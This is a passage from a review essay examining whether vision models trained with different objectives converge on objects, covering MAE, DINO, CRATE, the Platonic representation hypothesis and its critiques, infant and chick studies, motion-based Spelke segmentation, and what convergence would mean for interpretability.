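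The choice of layer can't explain MAE's results. Li and colleagues' best layer for MAE was only 13% of the way through the network, where tokens probably still describe mostly local appearance. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) reports that MAE clearly clusters patches by texture and colour, which would help a probe only when the parts of an object look alike. But Adeli and colleagues' readout extracted much more from MAE's last layer than this would suggest.

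Some of the difference may come from the strength of the probe. The readout is a small neural network that can combine two tokens in more complicated ways than the quadratic probe, which only adds up products of their entries. If MAE holds object information in a form those products don't capture, the readout could still find it. The more flexible a probe is, the more its score measures what information the tokens contain rather than their geometry.

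MAE may also have done worse because of the input size. Li and colleagues resized the images so that every model received the same 37 × 37 grid of patches as DINOv2, but MAE was trained on a 14 × 14 grid with most of the patches hidden. Running MAE at its original input size would show whether this matters.

The studies also test different abilities. The figure-ground photographs each contain one dominant object, so a network that recognises "dog" patches can do very well even if it cannot separate one dog from another. ImageNet photographs often have one dominant object too, which may be why the original DINO and the supervised network do so well on the figure-ground test. The pairwise test covers whole scenes in which several objects may belong to the same category.

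"Supervised" covers several training recipes, which further complicates the comparison. The supervised network with the top figure-ground score used a recipe called DeiT-3. So did both of Adeli and colleagues' supervised transformers, which did worse on that study's test than the other transformers. Since the recipe was the same, the reversal must come from the tests or the size of the networks. In the figure-ground study, DeiT-3 held up well when the researchers replaced the textures in the photographs, while the other supervised recipes lost accuracy.

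That study found that masked image models did best overall and supervised models worst, except for DeiT-3. But its masked group includes EVA-02 and BEiT-3, which learned partly from captions or labels, so the result doesn't show that filling in masked patches is the best way to learn about objects.

### CRATE, a supervised network that segments

Another way to test the importance of the training objective is to keep it fixed and change the architecture. Yu, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, did this with CRATE, a transformer whose layers they derived from an explicit mathematical goal. They assume that the tokens of an image lie close to a few low-dimensional subspaces, which are like flat sheets within the much larger space of possible tokens. Fur patches might lie near one sheet and grass patches near another. The goal is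 to maximise

$$R(Z) - \lambda \lVert Z \rVert_0 - R^c(Z; U)$$

Here $R(Z)$ is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the tokens $Z$ to a given precision, and $R^c(Z; U)$ is a bound on the number needed to encode their projections onto the subspaces $U$. The middle term is a penalty of $\lambda$ for each nonzero entry. The total is high when the tokens are varied overall but compact within each subspace, and when most of their entries are zero.

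Each layer of CRATE takes one approximate step towards this goal. Its attention step compresses the tokens towards the subspaces, and a second step makes the tokens sparse. Each attention head uses a single matrix for queries, keys and values, so a patch gives the most weight to patches that resemble it within that head's subspace. The network learns its subspaces from ordinary supervised classification.

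Yu and colleagues made masks from the attention maps, chose the best head for each network, and measured the overlap with human-drawn masks on PASCAL VOC 2012. All the networks used 8-pixel patches.

| Network | Training | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Labels | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| CRATE | Labels | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Ordinary transformer | DINO | 27.0 | 27.3 |

CRATE closes about three quarters of the gap between supervised training and DINO at the Small size, and just over half at the Base size. These networks got attention maps that follow objects without crops, a teacher network or the rest of DINO's training, so the architecture can partly substitute for that training.

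The baseline may be somewhat unfair because Yu and colleagues' attention maps come from the next-to-last layer, and an earlier layer-by-layer comparison found that supervised transformers outline objects better in their early and middle layers. CRATE also used labels, so it isn't an example of label-free discovery.

CRATE's success is partial evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. A pressure to encode an image compactly, with no reference to objects, led to regions that overlap with objects, as we would expect if objects are efficient summaries of photographs. Because the engineers chose an attention step that groups similar patches, the evidence is that these groups line up with objects such as dogs and cars, which the design does not guarantee.

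### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest claim about agreement between models. It proposes that neural networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the outside world only by its shadows. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and the hypothesis is that capable models reconstruct the world that produces them.

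To measure agreement, Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each model treats as similar. They take $n$ images and, for each image $i$, find the $k$ images with the most similar vectors in model A, $N_A(i)$, and in model B, $N_B(i)$. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

If a photograph of a dog has ten nearest neighbours in each model and three are the same in both, it contributes 0.3. A language model can also be compared if each image has a caption, because the caption's neighbours can stand in for the image's.

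Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data, using a collection of photographs of places. They sorted the models by how many tasks in a standard set each could do well. The strong models agreed more than the weak ones about which photographs were most alike, as measured by the nearest neighbours they shared. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia and found that better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, meaning the two models shared fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

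Some experiments come closer to comparing mechanisms. In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a simple learned connection and check whether the combination still works. A 2021 study using this method found that self-supervised networks align closely with supervised ones. Another study found individual units that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models.

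Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than a few, so general models have less room to differ. Larger models are more likely to reach the best solution if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which leaves fewer ways to fit the same data.

For an idealised case, they go further and derive the shared representation. Some models learn to tell pairs of observations that occur together from random pairs. In the ideal case, the similarity that such a model assigns to observations $a$ and $b$ is, up to a constant,

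$$\log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If a dog and a lead appear together eight times as often as they would by chance, their pointwise mutual information is $\log 8$. If every event in the world corresponded to exactly one image and exactly one sentence, co-occurrence probabilities would be the same for images and sentences, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities.

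Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, so this condition never holds exactly, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. The derivation also doesn't cover the models in the table above. Masked autoencoders and DINO aren't trained to distinguish true pairs from random ones. CLIP is, but it pairs images with captions rather than with other images.

A more basic limitation for object discovery is that the score compares whole images, generally using the class token for vision models. Two models could match perfectly on which photographs are similar and still differ on where the dog ends and the lawn begins. DINOv3's long training runs show that this can happen, because classification kept improving while patch affinities deteriorated.

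### Chance similarity and random networks

The first major problem with the evidence is that unrelated representations can get high similarity scores. Besides shared neighbours, researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' full tables of similarities between inputs and ranges from 0 to 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA rises with the length of the vectors even when the two models are unrelated. For two sets of independent random vectors of length $d$, one per image for $n$ images, the expected score is roughly $d/(n + d)$. With 1,024 images and vectors of length 1,024, that is about 0.5. Larger models have longer vectors, so their higher CKA scores make them seem to converge.

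Depth also raises the score expected by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model give 768 pairs of layers, and the best of 768 chance scores is higher than a typical one.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing between images and captions many times and repeat the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. They rescale the raw score so that 0 is the level that shuffled data rarely exceed and 1 is still perfect agreement. If the raw score is 0.6 and only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed 0.5, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

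Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA scores rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation fell to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the distances between them or on the overall geometry. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

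Shuffling shows how similar two models would look if their inputs were unrelated, but not how similar two untrained networks would look on the same inputs. Usama and Chang tested this with language models and found a higher average CKA for networks with random weights (0.864) than for trained ones (0.612). Their scores are not corrected for the number of dimensions, and with 800 questions the rough formula gives about 0.7 for random vectors with 2,048 dimensions. The trained models may therefore have had little real similarity, or the measure may be unsuitable for this number of questions. Either way, a high raw CKA score is not evidence that training made the models agree.

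The object results are more convincing on this point, because probes for figure and ground did much worse on untrained vision transformers, and the attention-based method for telling individual objects apart fell almost to chance.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues, in reply to Gröger and colleagues, that the important distinction isn't between local and global structure. It introduces a global measure that, like the neighbour score, ignores exact distances. The measure finds the shortest set of links connecting all the inputs in each model (a minimum spanning tree), then counts the links the two models share. This count also rose with model capacity after the correction, so the agreement extends beyond immediate neighbours.

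You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its length:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

$D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the rescaled lengths in the two models, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. As the test became stricter, agreement weakened and the upward trend flattened. This supports the view that distances converge less than relations do, although the stricter settings are very demanding. Even at the setting labelled moderate, $\tau = 0.01$, a 1% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.37, and a 10% difference reduces it almost to zero.

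### Does the agreement survive finer comparisons?

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that 1,024 images are too few to test whether models agree in detail. In such a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so two models can agree because there is no better alternative. In a collection of millions, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

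For DINOv2 and a language model, the shared-neighbour score with $k = 10$ was 0.135 on the original 1,024 images. With 15 million images to choose from, it fell to 0.008. The score stayed stable when $k$ grew in proportion to the collection, so the models agree about broad categories but not about fine distinctions. At one million images with $k = 10$, better language models also no longer agreed more with vision models. Even on the original images, recent language models did not continue this trend when Koepke and colleagues measured ability by reasoning and knowledge tests.

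Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, reply that the captions are partly to blame. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3 on several sets of captioned images. The correlation between a language model's score on a general-knowledge test and its agreement with DINOv3 was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy, and 0.66 on detailed captions that people wrote for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. The correlation didn't appear for mathematical ability, which has little to do with what images show.

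Herbst and colleagues' reply supports the trend, but it doesn't answer the objection about fine detail, because they again used 1,024 images and ten neighbours. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) report that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data, so they don't expect larger models to remove the mismatch. Their result counts against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which scale alone brings full agreement, but it is compatible with partial agreement about broad categories.

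### Agreement among vision models

Much of this dispute is about comparisons between vision and language models, which receive different information. Label-free object discovery depends more on whether vision models agree with one another, and the evidence for that convergence is considerably stronger. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to millions of images, pairs of models with the same type of input still had scores between 0.35 and 0.62. One of these pairs was DINOv2, which learned from crops, and CLIP's image network, which learned from captions. Herbst and colleagues found a peak of 0.538 between vision models on the Wikipedia images, compared with 0.143 between vision and language models.

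The remaining differences depend on the training objective. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tested whether models that are similar on one set of images are also similar on others. The objective affected this consistency more than architecture or model size did. Models trained on images and text had the most similar representations, whatever their architecture or training data. Self-supervised models were less similar to one another, but their similarity to other models varied less across datasets.

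The researchers suggest that captions and labels teach models particular categories, whereas self-supervised models solve very different tasks and aren't tied to those categories. This explanation, too, was offered after the fact. The pattern fits poorly with a simple version of convergence, because the models that agree most are the ones whose training included human descriptions of the images.

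## Separating natural structure from shared causes

Vision models trained in different ways find objects in partly the same places in a picture. The natural abstraction hypothesis attributes this to the structure of the world, but other things the models have in common could also explain it. People took the photographs and usually put one subject in the middle. Some training objectives assume that two crops of a photograph show the same thing. Most of the models are transformers, and researchers score the models against outlines drawn by human annotators.

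Researchers can test each of these shared causes by removing it and checking whether the grouping remains. This is more informative than testing another model of the same kind, as a small calculation shows.

### What another similar model adds

The probabilities in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that a typical vision model would group patches by object with probability 0.95 if objects are a natural abstraction, and with probability 0.80 if shared causes are entirely responsible. The second figure is high because the photographs, the training and the scoring all favour objects. If the two explanations start out equally likely, one model that groups patches by object changes the odds to

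$$1 \times \frac{0.95}{0.80} \approx 1.19$$

in favour of natural structure, a probability of 54%.

Repeating the step for nine models is valid only if their results are independent under each explanation. It would then give odds of $(0.95/0.80)^9 \approx 4.7$, or a probability of 82%. But if all nine learned from the same photographs, and the photographs made the first model group by object, they would make the other eight do so too. In the extreme case, the nine models amount to one observation, and the odds stay at 1.19.

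Testing a model trained without the suspected cause provides more evidence than testing any number of near-copies. Suppose such a model would group by object with probability 0.9 under natural structure but only 0.3 otherwise. If we start from even odds, success would move them to 3 to 1 in favor of natural structure, a probability of 75%. Failure would move them to 7 to 1 against it.

The calculation treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, but both can be partly right. Objects may be real structure in the world that well-framed photographs make easier to learn. Actual test results are therefore often a matter of how much grouping survives.

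### Photographs with a subject in the middle

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained networks on video that nobody had composed. The video came from head cameras that three children wore for an hour or two a week between the ages of 6 and 31 months, and many frames are blurred or dark. Orhan and Lake trained separate models on each child's recordings, using DINO, MAE and a third label-free method. The most video from one child was 194 hours, or about 3.5 million frames at five per second.

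They then ran seven classification tests and two segmentation tests, and expressed each score as a percentage of the score of a DINO model trained on all of ImageNet. The table gives the averages for DINO models of the same size.

| Training data | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| One child's video, range over three children | 64.5–69.7 |
| All three children's video | 70.2 |
| 200 hours of head-camera video from adults | 65.6 |
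| 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 74.5 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| None (random weights) | 18.6 |

The child-trained models still had some ability to locate objects. When a classifier was trained only to name a frame's category, the image regions it relied on often covered the right object, such as a basket, car or cat. However, these regions missed small objects and extended into neighbouring objects and surfaces. The child-trained models attended less to objects and more to backgrounds and contours than the ImageNet model did. They also did worse on a test that presents 50 familiar objects against new backgrounds.

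The ImageNet comparison complicates this apparent evidence that framing matters. Models trained on a tenth or a hundredth of ImageNet were also less focused on objects, although people had framed those photographs too. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network has to see objects against many different backgrounds before it can separate the two. That makes sense, because a network that only ever sees a toy on one carpet would gain little from representing them separately. The children's video has millions of frames but relatively few settings, so the experiment changed the variety of the data as well as the framing. Orhan and Lake estimate that a realistic amount of experience would be about a hundred times larger than their dataset, but leave open whether it would close the gap.

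Video from a child's head camera is also framed, since a child turns towards interesting things. A head camera doesn't capture eye movements. *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning* (Schaumlöffel, Roig and colleagues, 2025) added gaze to Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,600 hours of head-camera video from 931 people. Only 45 hours include recorded eye positions, so a model trained on those predicted where the wearer was looking in the rest. The researchers cropped each frame to a square around that point and trained a convolutional network to give similar outputs for frames close together in time.

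Training on the crops instead of the whole frame raised ImageNet accuracy from 49.0% to 50.6%, and raised the average on tests with fine distinctions, such as breeds of pet and makes of car, from 33.8% to 37.9%. The network also relied more on the object and less on the background. Crops of intermediate size worked best. The smallest crops, which often cut off part of the object, reversed the effect. Recognition of whole scenes got steadily worse as the crops shrank.

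Gaze itself added little. Cropping the centre of every frame, wherever the wearer was looking, gave average scores within one percentage point of those from gaze-based crops in every group of tests except the recognition of individual objects. Most of the benefit seems to come from a narrower view in the direction the head faces.

Object-centred data doesn't require a photographer, because anyone who turns towards things produces some of it. The gains were modest, though, and these tests measured recognition rather than the grouping of patches. Neither experiment's result was nearly as clear-cut as the success or failure in the illustrative calculation. Framing strengthens the focus on objects, but some object information remains without it.

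### Two crops of one picture

DINO is trained on the assumption that two crops of a photograph show the same thing, which is usually true when the photograph shows a single dog. A rectangular crop that covers more than half of a photograph's area must contain the photograph's centre, because it is more than half as wide and more than half as tall. The teacher's crops are typically about that large, so they usually include whatever the photographer put in the middle.

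Framing and cropping therefore reinforce each other. In a cluttered living room, one crop may show a toy and the other a sofa, and the loss then rewards whatever the two have in common, such as the lighting or the wallpaper. This would explain why the child-trained models depended so much on background. Schaumlöffel and colleagues similarly suggest that, in wide views, background features may satisfy the training objective more easily.

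DINO is trained to give different crops of an image similar representations, which may strengthen its grouping. Comparing crops is not necessary for grouping, though, because MAE learns to separate objects from backgrounds with a loss that never compares two crops. Studies disagree about how well MAE tells one object from another.

Another check trains the network to treat successive moments of a video, rather than crops of one image, as views of the same thing. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) did this with convolutional networks and head-camera video. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that matching frames up to a second apart, instead of two versions of one frame, raised ImageNet accuracy from 48.6% to 50.2%. Orhan, Wang and colleagues report in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) that video models learned more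 accurate and robust object representations than image models trained on the same child's recordings.

Learning from successive moments assumes that a scene changes little from one to the next. But this is a regularity of the physical world that any animal could exploit, and it doesn't depend on photographers' preferences. If object representations improve when a model learns from successive moments instead of crops chosen by an engineer, that is mild evidence for natural structure.

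### The same kind of network

Transformers with random weights show little object structure, so the architecture can't produce it without training. The architecture could still influence what training finds, but results from convolutional networks are evidence against this. The convolutional autoencoder also separated figure from ground. Caron and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that convolutional networks trained without labels also contain information about segmentation, although extracting it takes dedicated methods. The regions that Orhan and Lake traced for baskets and cats came from a convolutional network too.

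When the architecture changes, information about objects is preserved better than the ease of extracting it, and information that is hard to extract is weak evidence for natural abstractions.

Convolutional networks and transformers are also fairly similar learners. Orhan and Lake note that both build up features in layers and treat a pattern similarly wherever it appears in the image. Both learn by gradient descent, which adjusts millions of weights in small steps to reduce an error. Many neuroscientists doubt that brains learn this way. A stronger test needs learners that aren't artificial neural networks.

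### Outlines drawn by people

The last shared cause is in the measurement. If annotators drew the masks according to human conventions, a model may score well by matching those conventions, while a model that found a better way to divide up the image would score badly.

*Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the masks in COCO and ADE20K often don't follow physical structure. Some merge objects that can move separately, some split one object into parts, and some cover regions such as sky. Segment Anything (SAM), a widely used supervised segmentation model, often outlines things that never move independently, such as the logo on a bottle, a shadow or the lens of a camera.

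One proposed criterion for what counts as an object is physical and comes from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. A Spelke object is a collection of stuff that moves together when something pushes it. The seat and legs of a chair belong to the same object because pushing one moves the other, and a logo on a bottle isn't a separate object because it moves with the bottle.

Their test set, SpelkeBench, has 500 images. The researchers built most of it from an existing collection of masks, removing background regions such as sky and ground, and things that don't move in practice, such as kitchen sinks and traffic signs. They also annotated some images of robots at work. People made these masks too, but anyone can check the criterion by pushing an object, so annotators have less freedom than they would with a list of categories.

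### Infants and chicks

Spelke's criterion comes from research on infants, who have a notion of objects long before they can name any. She described it with several principles. Cohesion means an object holds together as it moves. Boundedness means it keeps its edges and doesn't fuse with the things it touches. Continuity means it travels along an unbroken path.

In a 1983 experiment, Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke repeatedly showed four-month-old infants a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. When the two visible ends had moved together, the infants later looked longer at a broken rod than at a whole one, which suggests that they had seen the ends as one rod and found the broken one new. When the rod had stayed still, they showed no such preference. The effect of movement also held when the ends differed in colour and shape.

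These infants had seen no web photographs, captions or category lists, so a concept of objects does not require any of these. But the infants and the annotators both have human brains, so the infants' agreement with adults is evidence about where the human concept starts, and only weak evidence that other kinds of learner would share it.

Chicks are less like us, and researchers can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) compared chicks with vision transformers. The chicks hatched in darkness, and each then lived alone in a chamber with two display walls. For the first week, the only object it saw was a virtual one turning through 60 degrees. In the second week, one wall showed that object from a new angle and the other showed an unfamiliar object. Newly hatched chicks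 become attached to what they first see, so a chick that recognises its object should spend more time near it. The chicks did so for all 11 new ranges of viewing angles, even though a new angle could change the image more than a change of object would.

The researchers rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine, recorded 80,000 images from a simulated chick's viewpoint in each, and trained transformers on them. The training used no labels or crops, and made each network's outputs more similar for frames within 300 milliseconds of each other. A linear classifier trained on the transformers' features then recognised the objects from new angles about as well as the chicks, or better. A masked autoencoder for video also matched the chicks, and convolutional networks did better than both kinds of transformer.

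The comparison gives the networks an advantage, because the classifier learned from labelled images of both objects, whereas each chick had seen only one before the test. A readout without labels also did better than chance, but Pandey and colleagues don't report that it matched the chicks. More importantly, recognising an object from a new angle is a different task from deciding which patches belong to it. In other experiments, chicks raised with a single object learned to separate objects from backgrounds, relying heavily on changes over time. Pandey and colleagues did not test the transformers on this, though some attention heads appeared to respond to whole objects and others to the floor.

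Even so, this experiment removes more shared causes at once than any other described here. It involved no photographers, annotated outlines or crops, and one of the two learners was a chick. Some shared causes remain, because bird brains have cells and circuits similar to those of mammals, and evolution has had a very long time to prepare chicks for a world of solid objects. A transformer that starts from random weights has had no such preparation, so evolution can't explain its success as it might explain the chick's.

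### Learning objects from motion

A network can also learn Spelke objects directly from video. Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference*, define them through pairs. Two pieces of stuff, $a$ and $b$, belong to the same object if, whatever action sets one of them in sustained motion,

$$\frac{\lvert v_a - v_b \rvert}{\lvert v \rvert} \approx 0$$

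where $v_a$ and $v_b$ are their movements and $\lvert v \rvert$ is the size of the overall movement. If someone slides a chair 50 centimetres, its legs also move 50 centimetres and the ratio is 0. A cushion lying beside it stays put, and the ratio is 1. When a dog walks a metre with its tail swinging 10 centimetres to one side, the ratio is 0.1, so the definition has to be approximate to count a dog as one object.

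The network EISEN takes a single still image and computes an affinity for each pair of locations, using the same key and query formula as self-attention. Motion in video provides the training signal. If two points move together, their affinity should be high, and if only one moves, it should be low. If neither moves, the pair provides no evidence, so training ignores it. Another procedure then turns the affinities into separate segments.

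When a robot arm lifts a lid, the two move together, so motion alone doesn't show that they are separate objects. Chen and colleagues solve this in rounds. The arm often moves with nothing in its grip, so the network learns to recognise it first. In the next round, the procedure subtracts the arm's own motion and treats whatever else is moving as a separate object. They modelled this on infants, who learn to pick out hands before they understand the objects that hands move.

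EISEN did substantially better than earlier label-free methods on simulated scenes and on real video of robots. It needs motion only during training, and it still worked when the objects in the test images differed from those in the training videos. This finding is about the world as much as the network, because a still image contains enough information to predict what would move together, even for unfamiliar objects.

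Venkatesh and colleagues later built SpelkeNet, which learns from internet videos to predict how a scene will move. To find an object in a still image, they give the network an imaginary push at one point, and it predicts how everything else would move. They repeat this with different pushes and group the points that tend to move together. SpelkeNet beat both DINO and SAM on SpelkeBench. This is unsurprising, since its training and the benchmark are both based on what moves together, but it does show that DINO's groups differ from Spelke objects often enough to matter.

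### Moving together and looking alike

Grouping by appearance puts two similar dogs standing side by side together, although they move separately, and splits a dog from its collar, although they move together. It also treats a lawn as one thing, although the lawn doesn't move at all. Grouping by motion gives the opposite answer in all three cases, so the two can't be exactly the same abstraction.

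The theory of natural latents similarly distinguishes the properties of an individual object from those it shares with others of its kind. Any part of a dog reveals both the dog's position and its coat colour. The position belongs to that dog alone, but another dog of the same breed may have the same coat colour. In most photographs, position and coat colour pick out nearly the same region, because one animal usually has one coat and stands in one place. A network trained on still images can therefore score well by learning only coat colour.

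Affinities between DINOv2's tokens barely separate two individuals of one category, and Chen and colleagues note that methods based on such affinities mostly either find a single object per image or group all the objects of a category together. Training on video may help models separate individuals. *Self-supervised Video Transformer* (2021) compares its attention maps with DINO's on two randomly chosen clips. DINO's attention is scattered over several objects, while the video model's attention follows a crawling baby in one clip and a person walking on their hands in the other. Two clips are only an illustration, and attention that follows a moving object doesn't show that the model represents the object's boundaries.

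Sabri and colleagues found attention heads in DINOv2 that separate two identical zebras, and these heads fit this account less neatly. Each tracks roughly the position of the whole animal, and any patch of the animal reveals that position. The motion account requires this kind of summary, but the network learned it from still images.

So the two abstractions are distinct, but still-image models seem to have a good substitute for the motion-based one, at least in some heads. A sharper test would use pictures where the criteria conflict, such as a hand holding a cup or a dog wearing a coat, and check which criterion these heads' outputs match.

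### Convergent or natural?

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, develops the worry about shared causes into a rival theory. It proposes that learners arrive at the same abstractions when they face similar pressures in similar environments, and that a change in architecture or training can end the agreement. The essay compares this to sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, which have similar bodies despite very different ancestors because that shape suits fast swimming. The shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look very different.

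Under the rival theory, too, the world has structure worth summarising. An exact description of an apple would need about $10^{25}$ numbers, but a few, such as its position and momentum, are enough for most purposes. Because every learner has limited memory and computation, brains and vision models should both represent bodies in space, according to the essay. Learners should share concepts such as chairs and money only if they study people or learn from human data.

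The two theories predict much the same thing for objects, so label-free object discovery can't distinguish between them. They differ about how deep the agreement goes. The essay's main example is a classifier that recognises apples until someone adds a pattern barely visible to people, after which it reports a toaster. The essay credits Fort and colleagues with a remedy, training classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. The changes needed to fool those classifiers made sense to people, such as a dark contour that turned a cloud into a mountain. The essay concludes that human-like visual concepts depend on a particular constraint on the network.

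The example fits the natural abstraction hypothesis about as well. A classifier that must give the same answer at every resolution has to rely on information present at every resolution. This requirement is close to the redundancy condition for natural latents. The constraint may have worked because it directed the network towards structure already in the images.

The same method could test object grouping. Researchers could alter a photograph slightly until a model's affinities grouped a dog with the lawn, then ask people whether they saw any difference. If changes people couldn't see were enough to alter the model's grouping, the agreement between models and people would be shallow, even if it was high on ordinary photographs.

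One reply to the essay complained that it doesn't clearly explain how an abstraction that belongs to the world differs from one that many similar learners use. The commenter thought the relevant pressures were to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, which nearly every learner faces. The commenter conceded that if learners had to share more than that, the hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting. The tests in this section bear on that concession. Some object information has survived changes of objective and architecture, but its quality has depended on the variety of the data and on access to motion.

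Another exchange was about whether the idea of a natural cluster makes sense. Colours that are close together in their red, green and blue components can be far apart in hue, saturation and lightness, so a cluster is natural only relative to some choice of description. A defender answered that the theory relies on information instead of distance. If a smooth distortion smears dots from two sources across the page, no clusters are visible, but the best short description of the dots still involves two sources. This is a good answer for the theory, but it doesn't cover the usual evidence from vision transformers, because the affinity between two patch tokens depends on the coordinates that the network happens to use.

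A more radical objection, from the philosophy of physics, is that there may be no single set of abstractions for all learners to find. Temperature and entropy are favourite examples of natural abstractions, but a gas's entropy depends on how physicists divide up its possible states, and the gas itself doesn't determine that division. Physics also uses different theories at different scales, and these don't always fit together. On this view, models agree because their data cover the same narrow part of the world. Cameras record the light that people can see, at speeds and resolutions that suit human eyes, and people decide where to point them. Satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people also designed the instruments that produce them.

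Much of this is compatible with chairs and dogs being natural abstractions, since which summaries are useful at a distance already depends on the scale of the learner. But it limits what the evidence from children, chicks and robots can establish, because they all use visible light and deal with things between a few centimetres and a few metres across. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* predicts that a learner that relies on sonar will form different abstractions from one that relies on vision, while the critic who stressed universal pressures expects many of them to be the same. One way to test this would be to train a network only on echoes from ordinary rooms and see whether it separates the chair from the floor and the cushion from the chair.

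## What convergence on objects would allow interpretability researchers to assume

Interpretability researchers study the inside of a trained network to work out how it produces its outputs. The work is slow, and most of it covers one network at a time. If networks converge on the same concepts, a researcher who finds a dog feature in one model can look for it in others. If those concepts also match human ones, the word "dog" will accurately describe that feature.

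*Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) gave an early version of this hope. It proposed studying networks through features, which are properties that some direction in a network's activity responds to, and circuits, which are sets of features and the weights that connect them. It also speculated that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", a claim it called universality.

Label-free object discovery seems to support universality, but only through a chain of inferences, each weaker than the last. Decoding objects from a model is not enough to conclude that the model uses them. It takes more evidence to conclude that other models have the same feature, more again to conclude that they compute it with the same circuit, and the most to conclude that abstract concepts such as human values will also match ours.

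### Does the model use objects?

Li and colleagues raised DINOv2's training loss by shuffling the same-object signal among patches, which is some evidence that the model uses the object information probes find in it. But a network can use that information in ways that the word "object" doesn't suggest.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, broke DINOv2's tokens into concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of vectors and rewrites each token as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each token had 768 entries, and its sum could use about eight of the dictionary's 32,000 vectors. These sums reproduced more than 88% of the variation in the tokens.

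The rewriting makes it possible to calculate which concepts a task relies on. Suppose a linear classifier scores a token $a$ for the class "rabbit" by its dot product with a vector $w$. If the dictionary vectors are $d_k$ and their weights in the token are $z_k$, then

$$a \cdot w \approx \sum_k z_k \,(d_k \cdot w)$$

so a concept's average contribution is its average weight times $d_k \cdot w$. A concept with an average weight of 0.5 and a dot product of 2 adds 1 to the rabbit score.

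For rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important concepts was active almost everywhere *except* on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They disappeared when the researchers masked the animal, so they are not background detectors. Each seems to mean that the animal is in the picture but not in this patch. Someone who looked only at a heatmap of the rabbit concept would conclude that the classifier relies on grass, when it relies on the rabbit.

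In DINOv2, the 50 concepts that mattered most for segmentation all followed the outlines of objects, while depth estimation relied on perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine detail. DINOv2 uses objects, but a researcher who found and removed a single "rabbit" feature could leave much of the network's information about rabbits in place.

### Does another model have the same feature?

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) searched for common units in eight vision models, including supervised networks, DINO, MAE, CLIP and three image generators. It ran 1,600 generated images through a generator and a recognition model, then correlated the activity of every unit in one with that of every unit in the other, across all images and positions. Two units matched if each was among the other's five most correlated units. A generator's unit counted as shared by several models only if it had a match in every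 one of them.

About 50 concepts typically survived for each dataset, including heads, hands and shirts, as well as contours, shading and skin tone. The matches could also carry information between networks. The researchers recorded the matched units' activity for a photograph of a dog, then searched for an input that would produce similar activity in a generator of cat pictures. The generated cat took on the dog's pose.

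The researchers attribute the shared concepts to the natural world. But most of the eight models were trained on ImageNet, so their shared training data could also explain the overlap. And 50 concepts is few compared with the many thousands of units in these networks.

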